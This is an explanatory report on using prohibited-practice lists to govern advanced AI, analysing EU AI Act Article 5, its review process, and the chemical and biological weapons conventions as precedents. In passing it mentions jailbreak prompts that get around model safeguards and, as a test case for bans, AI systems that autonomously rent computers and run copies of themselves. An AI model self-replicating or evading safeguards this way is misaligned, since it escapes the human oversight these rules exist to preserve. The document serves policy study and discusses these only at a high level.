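# Prohibited-practice lists as a way to govern advanced AI capabilities

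## What a prohibited-practice list is

A prohibited-practice list is a closed list of acts or systems that the law forbids, whatever precautions the actor takes. Such prohibitions exist in consumer protection, in arms control and, since the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, in AI law. The main alternative is graduated obligations, under which an activity stays lawful but carries duties, such as testing, reporting and safeguards, that increase with its risk. Governments can use either tool, or both, to control the most dangerous abilities of advanced AI systems.

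One example from consumer law is the European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), usually called the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Its annex lists practices that count as unfair "in all circumstances", such as advertisements that directly urge children to buy something. Courts must assess case by case whether other practices distorted anyone's choice, but they skip that step for listed ones. The stated reason for having a list is legal certainty, and only a revision of the Directive can change what is on the list.

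The list is supplemented by a general clause, which defines prohibited conduct by its purpose or effect and so covers practices nobody has listed. Under this clause, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. A trader who invents a new practice can therefore still break the law, but someone has to prove both elements.

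A statute can also combine a prohibited-practice list with graduated obligations. Under Recital 26 of the AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, rules should match the intensity and scope of the risk. The Act therefore prohibits certain practices and sets requirements for high-risk systems and transparency duties for some others. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, cites earlier precedents for prohibition in the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which rest on the claim that some categories of risk are intolerable and that managing them is the wrong response.

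### Licensing and liability

Two other legal tools are closely related to these, and it helps to sort all four by when the law intervenes. In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, Shavell (2003) distinguishes intervention before an act, after an act whether or not it caused harm, and after harm.

Licensing forbids an activity until an authority approves it. A restaurant, for example, may not open until it passes a safety inspection. Unlike a licensing system, a prohibited-practice list doesn't let applicants get permission by meeting set conditions.

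A prohibition usually penalizes the act itself, whether or not it causes harm. For example, the law punishes someone who shoots at another person and misses. Graduated obligations often use the same kind of penalty, but for failing to take a precaution rather than for the activity. In Shavell's example, running a hotel is legal, but a hotel without the required sprinklers pays a fine even if there is never a fire.

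Liability applies last, after harm has occurred. The activity is lawful, but whoever causes harm must pay for it. *Irredeemable Acts Rent Seeking and the Limits of the Legal System* (De Geest, 2014) connects this to legal scholar Robert Cooter's 1985 distinction between prices and sanctions. A price makes the wrongdoer bear the cost of the harm, which suits an activity like factory pollution, because the factory may produce far more value than it destroys. A sanction suits conduct that society wants to stop altogether.

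Liability deters less when the possible harm exceeds what the person responsible could pay. In Shavell's example, an act has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000 and brings the actor a benefit of 50. The expected harm is 100, so society is better off without the act. If the actor pays only when harm occurs, liability deters only people with assets of at least 500, since 10 percent of 500 is 50. A fine of 100 that is certain to follow the act, whether or not harm occurs, deters anyone with assets of at least 50. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) uses four factors to choose between liability and regulation: inability to pay, the chance that nobody sues, administrative cost, and whether the state or the private party knows more about the danger. A pandemic could easily cost more than any AI company could pay, so liability alone would be a poor fit for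 that hazard.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers also separate rules from standards. A lawmaker fixes the content of a rule in advance, while a court or regulator settles the content of a standard case by case. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, illustrates this with water pollution. A rule lists the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard forbids releasing hazardous substances and leaves a court to decide after the release which substances those are. The difference is one of degree. If everybody knows that courts will follow a particular government study of dangerous chemicals, Kaplow treats the standard as effectively a rule, because people can look up the answer before they act.

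Both bans and graduated obligations can be written as either rules or standards. "No manipulative AI" would be a ban in the form of a standard. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of each form of obligation for the most capable AI systems: a broad principle that systems should be safe and secure, and a specific rule that developers must test for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol. A prohibited-practice list is closer to a set of rules, though every vague word in an entry makes it more like a standard.

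*Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) argues that rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more for people to interpret and for courts to apply. Drafting is a one-off expense and interpretation recurs, so a rule is most likely to justify its drafting cost when a great many people face the same question. That is truer of a ban addressed to millions of users than of one addressed to the handful of companies that train the largest models.

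Rules can also be over-inclusive, catching harmless conduct, or under-inclusive, missing harmful conduct. In a fast-moving field, both errors grow as the wording ages. Some AI researchers see the same problem in red lines, which are proposed limits, legally binding or not, that AI systems or the people who build and use them must never cross. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one participant said of limits on AI that improves AI that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it.

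### What a ban can name

Bans on AI differ in what they prohibit. A use ban prohibits people from using an AI system for a named purpose. A behaviour ban prohibits an AI system from acting in a named way. A capability ban prohibits building or releasing a system that can do a named thing, even if it never does it. A ban can also prohibit a development activity, such as a type of training run (the long computation in which a model acquires its abilities from data).

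The sample wordings below concern an AI system that could help someone make a pathogen (a virus or other agent that causes disease). They are illustrations and do not come from any existing law.

| Object of the ban | Sample prohibition | Who breaks it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | No person may use an AI system to make a pathogen for the purpose of causing harm. | The user | When the user puts the system to that purpose |
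| Behaviour | An AI system must not give an unauthorised person actionable help in making a pathogen. | The system crosses the line; the law holds its developer or operator responsible | When the system gives the help |
| Capability | No company may release an AI system that can substantially raise a layperson's chance of making a pathogen. | The company | On the day of release |
| Development activity | No company may train an AI model on laboratory data about making viruses more contagious. | The company | When the training run starts |

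Suppose a company trains a model on such data in January and releases it in June, able to give a layperson real help. In September a user with bad intentions asks for that help, gets a detailed answer, and then fails in the laboratory. The company broke the development ban in January and the capability ban in June. In September the model's answer breaches the behaviour ban and the user breaches the use ban by starting to work with it, but no liability arises because nobody was hurt.

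Small changes to the story show further differences between the four bans. If the person asking in September is an unauthorised student with no wish to harm anyone, the use ban no longer applies, but the behaviour ban does. If the model gained its ability from ordinary biology textbooks, the company did not break the development ban, although the danger is the same. If the training run on forbidden data produced a model that was useless at biology, the company broke the development ban without creating any danger. The development ban is the easiest of the four to apply early, but breaking it is only loosely related to creating a hazard.

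The literature on red lines mostly covers uses and behaviours. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by members of its council on the future of AI, expects governments to enforce use bans mainly through penalties after the fact, as they do with other limits on human conduct, and behaviour bans partly through design requirements beforehand. The OECD's *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a blog post that represents only its contributors' views, goes further by proposing that developers show with high confidence, before deployment, that a system will refuse every request for help with biological weapons, including requests crafted to trick it. A developer could therefore violate this requirement before anyone had used the system.

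In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) divide bans slightly differently, into bans on uses, capabilities and outcomes. An outcome ban targets a harmful result regardless of how it came about. For enforcement, they link capability bans to testing in advance, use bans to policing conduct, and outcome bans to incident reports and liability.

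### General-purpose models, evaluations and safeguards

A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The AI Act's definition requires a model to show "significant generality" and be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, however the company brings it to market. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains this definition in *General-purpose AI models*.

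Capability evaluations are tests of what a model can do. Testers may give it expert questions or laboratory-planning tasks, or attack it as a hostile user would (red-teaming). For the pathogen hazard, the most direct test is an uplift study, which measures how much AI raises a person's chance of success beyond what other available sources would give. Testers compare people who have the model with people who have only, say, a search engine. Lawmakers have hardly begun to use uplift testing. Schwab and colleagues found it in two of the 136 evaluation provisions they collected.

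Safeguards keep a model from doing harm with abilities it has. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, monitor use and restrict who gets access. Whether safeguards are enough to comply with the law depends on whether it bans a behaviour or a capability. If the company's model had refused in September, the company would not have breached the behaviour ban. Whether it would have breached the capability ban is less clear. A regulator who tests the model with its safeguards switched off would still find the forbidden ability, while one who tests the product as customers receive it might not. The choice of test matters a good deal because some prompts, called jailbreaks, get around a model's safeguards.

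The older approach of banning particular products or particular uses works less well for general-purpose models. A product ban works well when the object has one main purpose, as a landmine does. But the model that could help someone make a pathogen may be the same one that helps a laboratory design a vaccine and a schoolteacher plan lessons, and banning it would remove those benefits too. A use ban keeps the benefits but leaves the dangerous ability available to every user, so enforcement depends on catching the few who abuse it, perhaps after they have succeeded. Schwab and colleagues add that training fixes a model's capabilities and every system built on the model inherits them, so a regulator who looks at one application at a time will not see the risk.

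A regulator could look at the model itself, but a company may not know when it starts a training run whether a capability ban will apply to the result. Schuett and colleagues note that capabilities can emerge unintentionally and unpredictably during training, though some researchers dispute this. Lawmakers have often used the amount of computation instead. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations poses systemic risk, and it places extra duties on the model's provider. Companies can count operations in advance, which makes this a good rule in Kaplow's sense. But computation is only a proxy for capability, and capability is only a proxy for risk, so Schuett and colleagues would use such thresholds as a first filter. Bans on development activities also need a legal basis other than the AI Act, which, as the European Commission's *Scope and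 objectives* explains, does not cover research and development before release.

Existing law still mainly prohibits uses of AI. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China, and left out defence law. They found 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI, of which 90 name a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the use bans are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability bans. None of the 127 specifies a level of ability at which it takes effect. Lawmakers may have written bans this way because they judged well what bans can achieve, or only because they already knew how to write them.

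Whether a flat ban is the right tool probably depends on the capability. Three useful test cases are autonomous self-replication, in which an AI system obtains computing resources and runs working copies of itself on them without human approval; manipulation of people; and help with building weapons of mass destruction.

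## Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 is the AI Act's prohibited-practice list. It had eight entries when the Act became law in 2024, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU added two more in 2026. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (García Majado, 2025) describes the listed practices as those that nobody can use without endangering the Union's fundamental rights and values.

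The table below paraphrases the eight original entries. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the full text of the article, with the recitals that explain it, in *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*.

| Point | Prohibited practice | What the wording depends on |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Manipulating or deceiving people so that their behaviour changes and significant harm is likely | Technique and effect |
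| (b) | Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same kind of result | Effect |
| (c) | Scoring people on their behaviour or personality, where the score leads to unrelated or disproportionate bad treatment | What happens with the score |
| (d) | Predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Purpose |
| (e) | Building facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV | Purpose and method |
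| (f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Purpose and place |
| (g) | Sorting individuals by biometric data to infer their race, politics, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation | Purpose |
| (h) | Live facial recognition and similar remote identification by police in public places, with three exceptions | Purpose and place |

Points (c) to (h) are use bans. Points (a) and (b) are closer to behaviour bans, because they cover a system that distorts people's behaviour even if nobody intended it to. None of the eight is a capability ban. In an example from the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), a city does not break Article 5 by installing cameras able to perform live facial recognition, but police break it if they use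 the cameras to identify passers-by indiscriminately.

The list is closed, but several entries contain terms that need interpretation, such as "significant harm" and "disproportionate". The Commission expects authorities to assess each case on its facts. Article 5 therefore leaves more to judgment than the annex to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, whose entries courts can apply without a case-by-case assessment.

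No entry mentions self-replication or help with weapons, and points (a) and (b) would be hard to stretch to cover either. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first yearly review of the list, concluded that these two points don't cover systems that generate sexual images of real people, because such systems don't manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that helps a willing user make a pathogen falls outside them too. A system that copies itself onto rented computers might not influence any human decision. The guidelines also call for a narrow reading of every ban, because the bans carry the Act's highest fines.

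### Acts and exemptions

Points (a) to (g) each cover placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. Placing on the market means making a system available in the EU for the first time in the course of business, free or paid, whether as a download, as a cloud service or inside a device. Putting into service means supplying a system for its first use, to a customer or within the supplier's own organisation. The Act does not define use, which the European Commission reads broadly enough to include unforeseeable misuse. Point (h) covers only use, so a company may sell live facial recognition systems even though the police are rarely allowed to use them.

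The bans apply both to providers, which develop a system and bring it to market, and to deployers, which use it professionally. A provider outside the EU must comply if it sells in the EU or if customers there use the system's output. The Act exempts much free and open-source software from its other rules, but not from Article 5.

The bans also apply to general-purpose systems, for which the Commission considers the provider's precautions relevant. Under its guidelines, a provider must not release a system that is reasonably likely to behave, or be used, in a prohibited way, and should build in feasible and proportionate safeguards. Providers can do little to prevent some prohibited uses. The developer of a model that can infer emotions may have no way of knowing whether a customer is analysing employees or patients. It can forbid the use in its terms, explain the ban in its instructions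 and act when it learns of misuse. A provider that does all this has probably complied, even if an employer later breaks the ban. Article 5 therefore works partly like a graduated obligation for general-purpose systems.

AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes are outside the Act, whoever operates them. The exemption can cover a private contractor working for an intelligence agency, but a company that sells the same system to both intelligence agencies and police must comply with the Act. A defence laboratory's system for designing pathogens would fall outside the Act, even if other laws applied to it.

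Research, testing and development before release are also exempt. Developers may, for instance, experiment with manipulative techniques that they could not lawfully put in a consumer product. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. In one of the Commission's examples, a town that wants to test live facial recognition on volunteers during a street carnival must follow the Act's rules for such systems unless it uses one of the Act's special testing regimes.

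It is less clear whether Article 5 applies when a company uses an unreleased model itself. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, points out that the guidelines count in-house development as putting a system into service, while the Act exempts development before that stage. This matters for companies that run their most capable models internally for months before release. Article 5 applies if that counts as the company's "own use", but not if it counts as testing.

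Private individuals have no duties as deployers when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. But criminal activity never counts as purely personal, even when the offender seeks no profit.

### Police use of live facial recognition

Point (h) prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for three purposes. They may use it to search for missing persons and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. Finally, they may use it to locate or identify suspects in sixteen categories of serious crime, provided the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

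These exceptions apply only where a member state has passed a law permitting some or all of them. The police must then assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and obtain authorisation for each use from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they may start at once and apply within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results.

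The European Commission uses a city festival to illustrate the limits of the ban in point (h). Police break the ban if they compare every visitor's face with a watchlist in the hope of finding someone wanted. They may be allowed to look for a particular man named in a European Arrest Warrant for drug trafficking if they have his photograph and reason to think he will attend. They may never use the technology to find a shoplifter. A shopping centre that looks for shoplifters for itself falls outside point (h) because it is not enforcing the law, though data protection law may still prohibit the practice.

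Point (h) therefore works much like a licensing system, except that the law fixes the acceptable purposes in advance, so a court cannot approve a new one. Systems that escape a ban through an exception usually count as high-risk, so they face graduated obligations instead. A ban on a dangerous AI capability could include a similar exception for an approved biosecurity laboratory, but only if some authority had the expertise to judge its applications.

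### Fines, dates and enforcement

Authorities can fine a company that breaks Article 5 up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined, which matters because some of the bans mainly concern the police. EU institutions face fines of up to €1.5 million.

National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that police product safety, enforce the bans, and anybody can complain to them. In cross-border cases, the Commission can decide whether a practice is prohibited. Member states have mostly divided the work among several bodies. An Irish bill described by the Future of Privacy Forum would have the central bank enforce the bans in financial services and the Workplace Relations Commission enforce the ban on reading workers' emotions. The media and data protection regulators would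 take parts of the rest. Such bodies know the settings in which the original eight practices occur, but they would find it harder to judge whether a model gives real help with a pathogen.

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, including to systems already on the market, but sources give different dates for the start of enforcement. The articles on penalties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The second wave of AI Act provisions enters into force*, and the Future of Privacy Forum treats that as the date when authorities could enforce the bans. The European Commission's yearly review gives 2 August 2026. The timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* helps to reconcile the two dates, because it sets an early date for the chapter on penalties but not for the chapter on market surveillance, which contains most of the authorities'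 powers and the right to complain.

The bans were binding in the meantime. According to the Commission, they have direct effect, meaning that people affected by a prohibited practice can ask a national court for an injunction without waiting for a regulator.

The Commission published its guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect, and formally adopted them that July, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). They run to more than 130 pages but are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret Article 5 authoritatively. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the February 2025 text doesn't cover the two bans added in 2026.

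In early 2026, a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action under Article 5. *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, lists formal investigations by the Commission, the Irish data protection authority and two British regulators into AI-generated sexualised images, such as those from X's Grok tool. These investigations presumably rest on other laws, because the Commission had already told a member of the European Parliament that the original bans did not cover sexual deepfakes (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*), and the British regulators do not enforce the AI Act. Since the authorities' main powers date only from August 2026, it's too early to tell whether the threat of large fines changes what companies do.

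### How the list changes

Only new legislation can change Article 5. The Commission makes a proposal, and Parliament and the Council must both agree on a text. The Act's list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, is easier to amend. The Commission can add, modify or remove entries by delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

The Act also sets criteria for the Commission's changes to Annex III, but Article 5 has no such criteria. A new entry in Annex III must fall within one of eight areas, such as employment or law enforcement, and must pose a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Commission considers how severe and how probable the harm is, including potential harm. To remove an entry, it must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that the change would not reduce overall protection.

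This difference is defensible. A ban takes a product off the market and exposes its maker to the largest fines, so there is a good argument that elected lawmakers should decide. But this makes the law slower to respond if a new AI capability turns out to be dangerous, because the Commission cannot ban it on its own authority. Annex III would not be an easy substitute, since it classifies systems by their intended purpose, and companies do not market models for capabilities such as copying themselves.

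The 2026 change to Article 5 shows how fast legislation can move. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to simplify the AI Act. The package originally left Article 5 alone, but members of Parliament and national governments then pressed for bans on AI systems that create intimate deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. The final regulation, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dates from 8 July 2026, and the new bans apply from 2 December 2026. Just over a year from proposal to application is quick for EU law. Two things helped: a suitable bill was already under negotiation, and the harm was already public.

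### The first yearly review

*Article 112* requires the European Commission to assess once a year whether either list needs amending, and to propose amendments where necessary, taking developments in technology into account. The first review was due in August 2025, but the Commission did not issue the report, COM(2026) 234, until 20 May 2026.

Because the Act contains no test for adding a ban, the European Commission inferred one from the Act's purpose. It requires at least two conditions, both of which a proposal must meet:

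- New or emerging AI practices undermine EU values or the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and the current list does not cover them.
- A gap remains even after taking other EU legislation into account.

The Commission also looks for "substantial evidence" and for practices that are especially harmful and abusive. It collected its evidence from member states, a public consultation and reports of AI incidents.

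Most member states at a May 2025 meeting saw no need to amend Article 5, and nine said so in writing. Their main reason was that the bans had only just begun to apply, so there was little experience to judge them by. This was a reason to wait before amending the list, but it does not establish that the list was complete.

One member state suggested banning AI systems intended to create or spread malware that could damage critical infrastructure, breach databases or threaten fundamental rights. The Commission replied that other EU law, including cybersecurity legislation and a directive on attacks against information systems, seemed to cover the risk sufficiently, and it left the idea for further monitoring. A general-purpose model that was very good at writing malware would have remained lawful under the suggested ban, because the ban depended on a system's intended purpose.

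The public consultation drew 547 responses, 409 of them from organisations, with companies as the largest group. Slightly more than 10 percent of respondents proposed additional bans. The Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied, so the remaining share of nearly 90 percent is not a reliable measure of support for the list. The consultation was mainly about the rules for high-risk systems.

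Several respondents wanted to extend the ban on emotion recognition to sensitive settings such as migration, where the Act currently treats it as high-risk. The Commission saw no immediate need, citing a lack of empirical evidence that the high-risk rules were failing to protect people. Those rules had not yet started to apply, so nobody could have supplied such evidence. Lawmakers have since postponed the rules for these systems to December 2027.

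For incidents, the Commission relied mainly on an OECD database that draws on public sources, mostly news coverage. It screened 3,791 reports from January 2024 to May 2025. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or under other EU law, and about a tenth concerned products such as medical devices and self-driving cars, which another part of the Act covers. The Commission excluded incidents it classed as hypothetical, meaning they posed a risk but had caused no harm when reported. It kept some 1,100 reports, about 30 percent of the total, for closer analysis, and roughly two thirds of those were relevant to Article 5.

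This screening pointed to two problems: the sexual deepfakes that lawmakers later banned, and AI systems built for scams and fraud, which the Commission thought points (a) and (b) might already cover if the financial harm was significant. The database entries were often too brief to classify with confidence, and many described incidents outside Europe. They were also a year old, which is a long time in AI, when the report came out.

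### Capabilities that have not yet caused harm

As worded, the Commission's two conditions could cover a capability that has not yet hurt anyone, because a practice can be "emerging" before it causes harm. Releasing a system also counts as a practice under the Act, so lawmakers could write a capability ban as a prohibition on placing certain systems on the market. Help with weapons of mass destruction has a clear connection to the right to life, which the Charter protects. Self-replication is harder to connect to a particular right because the damage depends on what the copies do.

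Showing a gap in other law would be harder. A proposal on weapons would probably get the same reply as the one on malware, since other laws already prohibit making such weapons and the AI Act places separate duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The European Commission accepts that other laws can address a problem differently and leave some of the risk uncovered. It could therefore reach a different conclusion on weapons than on malware, but it would need a reason to treat the two differently.

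The biggest obstacle is the kind of evidence the review uses. Testers might find that a model can rent computers and run working copies of itself on them before any model has done so outside a test. The Commission would probably classify news reports of the finding as hypothetical and set them aside. It might keep reports of a near miss, because it did consider damage that was reasonably likely to result from an incident. Member states would have no practical experience to report. If a few respondents to a consultation cited the test results, the Commission could ask for proof that milder rules had failed, as it did with emotion recognition. It would most likely leave the capability for monitoring.

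Lawmakers did not hold the original list to this standard. In the recitals, as they appear in Mishcon de Reya's copy, they justify several of the bans by what AI "can" or "may" do. Social scoring, for example, "may lead to discriminatory outcomes", and in the recital on manipulation they mention brain-machine interfaces and virtual reality as technologies that could make manipulation worse. Parliament and the Council were willing to act on harm they could foresee, and they can do so again, since the two conditions guide only the Commission's own review.

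The Commission could also change its method without new legislation. Article 112 calls for an objective and participative way of evaluating risk, and does not require evidence from past incidents. A later review could therefore give weight to capability evaluations, which can show that a model is dangerous before anyone is hurt.

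## The chemical and biological weapons conventions

Article 5 of the AI Act has no general clause, and the Act exempts defence. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, opened in 1993, differ from it on both points. Each defines the weapon it bans mainly by purpose, and both bind governments and their armed forces. People who favour flat bans on AI capabilities often cite these arms control treaties as precedents. Only the chemical treaty has inspectors, so the two records give some idea of what verification (checking by someone other than the regulated party) adds to a ban, though the weapons differ too much for a clean comparison.

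### The general purpose criterion

States that join the Chemical Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. They also promise never to help anyone else do so, which might cover an AI developer whose model gave such help. The scope of these promises depends on what counts as a chemical weapon.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the *Chemical Weapons Convention*. The treaty defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. It counts all toxic chemicals, and the ingredients for making them, as chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose. Lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion, which is unrelated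 to general-purpose AI models.

The Chemical Weapons Convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for four kinds of purpose: peaceful purposes such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals, such as testing gas masks; military uses that don't rely on poisoning anyone, such as burning toxic rocket fuel; and law enforcement, including riot control. Police may therefore fire tear gas at rioters, but an army may not use it as a method of warfare.

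The Chemical Weapons Convention has a closed list of permitted purposes and forbids all others, whereas Article 5 of the EU AI Act lists prohibited practices. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* points out that the convention does not define "chemical weapons purposes".

The criterion is a general clause because it covers chemicals that nobody has listed, or even invented. The OPCW applies it to drugs that act on the central nervous system, which the treaty doesn't name, and to weedkillers if someone uses them to poison people. In Kaplow's terms it is a standard, so somebody has to judge what the holder intended. The condition about types and quantities makes that easier, because an inspector can measure how much of a chemical is in a tank and ask what it is for.

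### The three schedules

The treaty also contains three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which are used for verification rather than to define what is banned. States must declare certain activities with the listed chemicals to the OPCW, and inspectors visit the plants. These rules are strictest for the most dangerous chemicals, but the ban on chemical weapons applies equally to all of them.

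| Schedule | Kind of chemical | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or no peaceful use | Sarin, VX, ricin | A state may hold at most one tonne in total, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes only, with declaration and inspection of the main facilities |
| 2 | Some peaceful use, but a significant risk | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks | Declaration above yearly amounts of 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical; inspection above ten times those amounts |
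| 3 | Large-scale industrial use | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Declaration of plant sites making more than 30 tonnes a year; inspection above 200 tonnes |

One criterion for listing a chemical in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention is that it was developed or used mainly as a weapon, according to the *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a World Federation of United Nations Associations briefing for student delegates. Schedule 1 is the part of the treaty most like an ordinary list of prohibitions, because it restricts how much of a chemical a state may hold and for what purposes. But the treaty would still ban sarin as a weapon if states removed it from the schedule. Inspectors can also visit large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, since some of those plants could switch to making more dangerous ones.

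Phosgene shows how the criterion and the schedules work together. Armies used this choking gas in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make polyurethane foam and hard plastics. A company that makes 5,000 tonnes a year and turns all of it into plastic is acting lawfully under the criterion. Because phosgene is on Schedule 3, the company's government must declare the plant, and inspectors may visit it. A firm that makes 20 tonnes a year for pesticides is also acting lawfully, but it makes too little to require a declaration.

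Suppose an army puts 20 tonnes of phosgene into artillery shells. The amount is again below the industrial threshold, but phosgene meant for use as a weapon is a chemical weapon in any quantity. The shells are chemical weapons too, and the state must declare and destroy both. If a company stored far more phosgene than its customers or its own plant could use, that phosgene would also count as a chemical weapon, whatever the company said about its plans, because the quantity would not fit the stated purpose.

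Chlorine, an even more common industrial chemical, is on none of the schedules, so the rules for listed chemicals don't require anyone to declare a chlorine plant. Chlorine is still a chemical weapon when someone drops a barrel of it on a village.

States can change the schedules more easily than the treaty itself. A technical change recommended by the OPCW's 41-state Executive Council takes effect unless a member objects within 90 days. If one does, the conference of all members decides. One of the AI Act's two lists is likewise easier to amend than the other, but the hard-to-amend part of the chemical treaty is a general clause that seldom needs amending.

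### The Novichok agents

The Novichok nerve agents are the best test of this design. Soviet chemists developed them in the 1970s and 1980s, largely in secret, and none was on a schedule when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997. The general purpose criterion still banned them as weapons from that day for every state that had joined.

On 4 March 2018 someone used a Novichok agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived, but a local woman died that July after contact with a discarded bottle of the poison. In April 2018 the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the substance. On 27 November 2019 the member states agreed to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, their first change to the schedules. The change took effect on 7 June 2020.

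A closed list alone would have left Novichok weapons lawful for the 23 years between those dates. With the criterion in place, Britain and Russia argued about who had carried out the attack and did not have to argue about whether the treaty covered the poison. But because the schedules omitted these chemicals, states had no routine duty to declare them and inspectors had no routine reason to look for them.

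The updated list soon proved incomplete. In August 2020, less than three months after the change, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. OPCW laboratories found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled the new entries but was not among them. The criterion covered this agent too, although neither it nor the list prevented the poisonings. A list of forbidden AI capabilities would probably need a similar criterion to cover what it omits, since a developer can alter a model more easily than a chemist can alter a nerve agent.

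### Chemical inspections and their record

A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare its chemical weapons within 30 days, with exact locations and amounts, and then let inspectors check the declaration on site. It may move the weapons only to a destruction plant, where inspectors monitor the work. The original members had to destroy all their chemical weapons by 2007, ten years after the treaty took effect.

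The OPCW also inspects civilian industry. It had completed 3,000 of these inspections by 2015, according to Diplomat Magazine's *The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) today* (2015), and more than 80 of its 191 members then had plants subject to inspection. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can request a challenge inspection at any site, at short notice. No member did so in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser. The OPCW can also investigate alleged use of chemical weapons, and it sends samples to a network of laboratories that must keep passing proficiency tests.

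The main success of the Chemical Weapons Convention is the destruction of declared stockpiles. Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents and destroyed all of it, according to India's national authority for the treaty, the NACWC. Fourteen states declared 97 production facilities, then destroyed 74 and converted 23 to other uses. The United States destroyed the last declared munition, a rocket filled with sarin, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023 (NACWC, *Demilitarisation*), 16 years after the original deadline.

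These figures cover only what states declared. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up a large stockpile. UN and OPCW investigators later concluded that Syrian government forces had kept using sarin and chlorine. Member states suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 and restored them in July 2026, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs from Assad's undeclared weapons. Inspectors had questioned Syria's declaration for years but got full cooperation only after the government changed.

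Almost every state has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Egypt and North Korea have never signed it, and Israel has signed but not ratified it. Inspections worked well with governments that had decided to disarm. Inspectors also found evidence of cheating by one government that had not decided to disarm, but the inspections did not stop it.

### The biological ban

The Biological Weapons Convention also defines its ban by purpose. Article I, reproduced on the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Biological Weapons Convention*, bars states from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping microbes or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. It also bans weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. The article doesn't mention use, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925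 already prohibited, but the members have since agreed that the convention rules it out.

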